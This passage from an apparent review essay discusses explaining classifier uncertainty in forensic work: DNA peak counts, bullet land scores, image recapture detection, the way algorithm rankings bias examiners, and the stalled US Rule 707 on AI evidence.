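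Small peaks were the hardest to classify, and they are the kind a minor contributor would be expected to leave. A model that receives only the finished count of 98 can't reflect that doubt. If each of the two peaks independently has a 50% chance of being an artefact, there is a 25% chance that the count should be 96, where the model's answer changes from four contributors to three. An explanation that traced the doubt to those two peaks would let the examiner check them on the chart. Büthker's network could supply the probabilities if they were well calibrated, but the thesis evaluates only how well the network classifies peaks and doesn't test how examiners use it.

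Büthker also used an autoencoder, but to learn the general shape of DNA data before training on labelled peaks, not to measure uncertainty. This pretraining improved accuracy when fewer than 1,000 profiles were available.

### Checking a bullet comparison at each step

Uncertainty in a bullet comparison can also arise several steps before the final score. A gun's barrel leaves fine scratches on a bullet, and an examiner compares two bullets under a microscope to judge whether they came from the same barrel. She can report an identification, an elimination, an inconclusive result, or that the bullets are unsuitable for comparison. American scientific bodies criticised such methods in 2009 and 2016 because they were subjective and lacked known error rates, and researchers have since developed programs that score the similarity.

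Krishnan and Hofmann (2021) argue in *Hierarchical Decision Ensemble(s)* that examiners should be able to check such a program at each level of its work. The scratches lie on lands, which are shallow strips that raised parts of the barrel press into the bullet. The bullets in their example have six. The program works as follows:

1. It scans the surface of each land.
2. It takes a cross-section near the base of the bullet, called a profile.
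3. It cuts off the grooves at both ends and subtracts the overall curve, which leaves a line of small peaks and valleys called a signature.
4. It aligns the signatures of two lands and measures their similarity in several ways.
5. A random forest turns these measurements into a score for the pair of lands.
6. The program combines the land scores into a score for the two bullets.

An examiner can recognise faults at many of these steps without understanding the random forest. If the scan shows that metal has flaked off, or the program has mistaken part of a groove for scratches, she has a reason to discount the scores that follow.

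The land scores can also show where the uncertainty is. Two bullets with six lands each give 36 pairs of lands. If both bullets came from the same barrel, only six pairs should match, and they should follow the same order around both bullets. The bullet score might be the average of those six pairs' scores.

| Bullets | Scores of the six land pairs | Bullet score |
|---|---|---|
| One damaged land | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.80 |
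| Weak marks throughout | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 |

The bullet score alone would not distinguish one damaged land from weak marks throughout. If one land is damaged, the examiner can confirm the damage on the scan and rely mainly on the other five pairs. If the marks are weak throughout, no single fault accounts for the doubt, and an inconclusive result may be more appropriate.

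Krishnan and Hofmann oppose systems that merely recommend a conclusion. They cite an experiment in which only 4 of 104 people relied on the single best cue to make decisions, while the rest tried to combine all the information they had. Examiners would likewise combine a recommendation with their other information, and it would not encourage them to investigate. Krishnan and Hofmann also cite an experiment in which people who received verbal versions of statistical information one stage at a time reached conclusions close to those of a statistical model.

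These findings come from other tasks, so they support the order of the steps only indirectly. Krishnan and Hofmann also expect their framework to produce fewer inconclusive results, but this would be an advantage only if the additional conclusions were right. For a badly damaged bullet, "inconclusive" may be the correct answer.

### Images with too little evidence

Some programs assess whether a sample can support any conclusion before classifying it. *Forensicability Assessment of Questioned Images in Recapturing Detection* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to images that may be photographs of a printed picture or a screen. People use such copies to fool face recognition, and the traces that reveal them are easily lost in a blurred image. In one test on documents, blurred and noisy images accounted for more than 80% of a program's errors. People with experience in image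 processing also struggled, classifying only 68% of 50 difficult documents correctly.

The network gives each image a score for quality and another for how clearly it looks genuine or copied. It combines the two to measure whether the image holds enough evidence, and the system turns away images that score too low. The performance measure is the equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where the system wrongly accepts copies as often as it wrongly rejects genuine images.

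| Face images | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| All | 33.75% |
| After removing the 30% with the least evidence | 19.23% |
| Those 30% | 56.48% |

The detector performed worse than chance on the removed images, which is a good result for the score. However, the 19% error rate on the remaining images would still be far too high for a criminal case.

The two parts of the score could also serve as a simple explanation of why the detector is uncertain. Two of the examples from Chen and colleagues show the difference. One is a blurred face with hardly any usable traces, so the uncertainty comes from a lack of evidence, which earlier sections called vacuity. The other is a sharp face in natural light with reflections on the glasses, where some signs suggest a genuine image and others a copy. This conflict in the evidence is dissonance. An examiner could study the reflections but could do little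 about the blur.

When an image scores too low, the system asks the user to take another photograph. That works for someone logging in to a bank account, but an examiner with a single frame from a security camera would have to report that the image is insufficient. A low score would not be enough to defend that answer in court, where she would need to say what the image lacks.

*Don't Guess, Escalate* (Boato, Montibeller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar rule for systems that combine many detectors of fake images, video and sound. An AI agent would choose the detectors, compare their results and decline to answer when the detectors disagree or the evidence is weak. It would also record which tools it had used and explain its conclusions in terms that a judge or journalist could follow. The paper notes that forensic detectors' confidence scores are rarely calibrated, and that nobody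 knows much about how the scores behave on new kinds of material.

They also stress that a system should account for overlap between detectors. Suppose two detectors each give a likelihood ratio of 9 for a fake. The combined ratio is 81 if their evidence is independent, but still 9 if both respond to the same trace of image compression. An explanation that listed the two results without mentioning the overlap would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

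This is a position paper and does not test a working system. Passing a case to an examiner helps only if she has information the system lacks, such as the original file or knowledge of the camera. If the image holds too little evidence, she may guess as the system would have.

### How algorithms sway examiners

Fingerprint and face examiners often begin with a list of candidates that a program has ranked by similarity. The ranking works as a kind of confidence score and can influence what examiners conclude.

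In *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) tested whether the position of a matching print in a list affects examiners' decisions. During normal casework, they gave 23 fingerprint examiners 3,680 lists totaling 55,200 comparisons, and varied the position of the matching print. Examiners were more likely to identify the wrong print when it was near the top of the list, even if the right one appeared further down. The position of the matching print also affected how often they missed it or reported an inconclusive result.

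In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed people pairs of face photographs already labelled as the same person or different people. Across three experiments, people were less accurate when the label was wrong. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) replicated the effect with 376 volunteers in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*. The labels changed how similar two faces had to look before volunteers called them a match, but did not make volunteers worse at telling matching pairs from others. The effect was the same whether volunteers were told the label came from a computer or a person.

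The participants in the two face studies were not forensic examiners, who might be better at resisting a wrong label. But the fingerprint study found an effect in professionals at work, and wrong advice can also sway clinicians. Such influence creates another problem in court. If a program ranks a suspect's print first and the examiner then identifies it, a jury may hear two pieces of evidence that agree, although the ranking partly caused the identification.

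A laboratory can reduce this problem by shuffling the list and hiding the scores until the examiner has recorded her own conclusion. It would also have to withhold any uncertainty explanation until then, because a map of doubtful regions would show her which areas the program used.

No study described here shows whether explaining a classifier's uncertainty makes forensic examiners more accurate. None of these experiments included uncertainty explanations, and the DNA study did not measure accuracy. A trial would need prints, bullets or DNA profiles from known sources. Researchers should also compare error rates at the same share of inconclusive results, because an examiner who reports more of them will make fewer errors simply by answering less often.

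### What courts require

In the United States, federal Rule of Evidence 702 already covers an examiner who relies on a classifier. The side that calls her must show that her methods are probably reliable and that she applied them reliably. The rules leave a gap for witnesses who are not experts. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

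Proposed Rule 707 would apply the tests of Rule 702 to such output. The original wording, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of basic scientific instruments. The public could comment on it from August 2025 to February 2026 (Proskauer, *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, so the judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) narrowed the draft to artificial intelligence. In May 2026, however, the committee decided not to advance the rule.

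Rule 707 is therefore not in force, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that more than three years would pass before it could take effect. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* mentions a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bellin adds that the states have not agreed on a solution either.

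The revised draft still gives the clearest picture of what American judges might ask about a classifier. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, and it would require advance notice to the other side. The committee's note suggests that a court consider:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
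- whether others can reproduce or audit the output
- whether independent evaluators have tested the system
- whether the other side has received enough information about how and why it works

The note says that a court should usually find a method unproven if nobody can explain how the system reached its result. But it allows an expert to overcome this by describing how developers trained the system and showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. The note does not suggest that a good explanation could make up for missing validation. Putting validation ahead of explanation seems right, because an explanation can be clear and persuasive even when the classifier is wrong.

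"Similar circumstances" is a demanding test for a classifier whose accuracy varies from case to case. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the overall error rate was 34%, but the rate was 19% for images with more evidence and 56% for those with less, so the overall figure would have been misleading for almost any image. An uncertainty score can help a court find the error rate that applies to the sample in question if the laboratory has measured error rates separately for high and low scores. Uncertainty scores are not on the committee's list, but a lawyer could reasonably ask for those error rates under its second point.

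People in court may not ask how uncertain a classifier's result is. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people who work in or with American public defenders' offices about forensic software such as face recognition and DNA analysis. The interviewees said that judges and jurors accepted the results uncritically and that there was too little money to hire experts. Several had seen prosecutors or software companies withdraw the evidence once a judge allowed the defence to examine the program.

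A defence lawyer without an expert could do little with a list of 19 Shapley values. An explanation such as "the program's result would have been three instead of four if two of the 98 peaks were artefacts" would be more useful, because she would know to ask the examiner about artefacts. But she can ask only if the laboratory saves the explanation with the result and discloses both.
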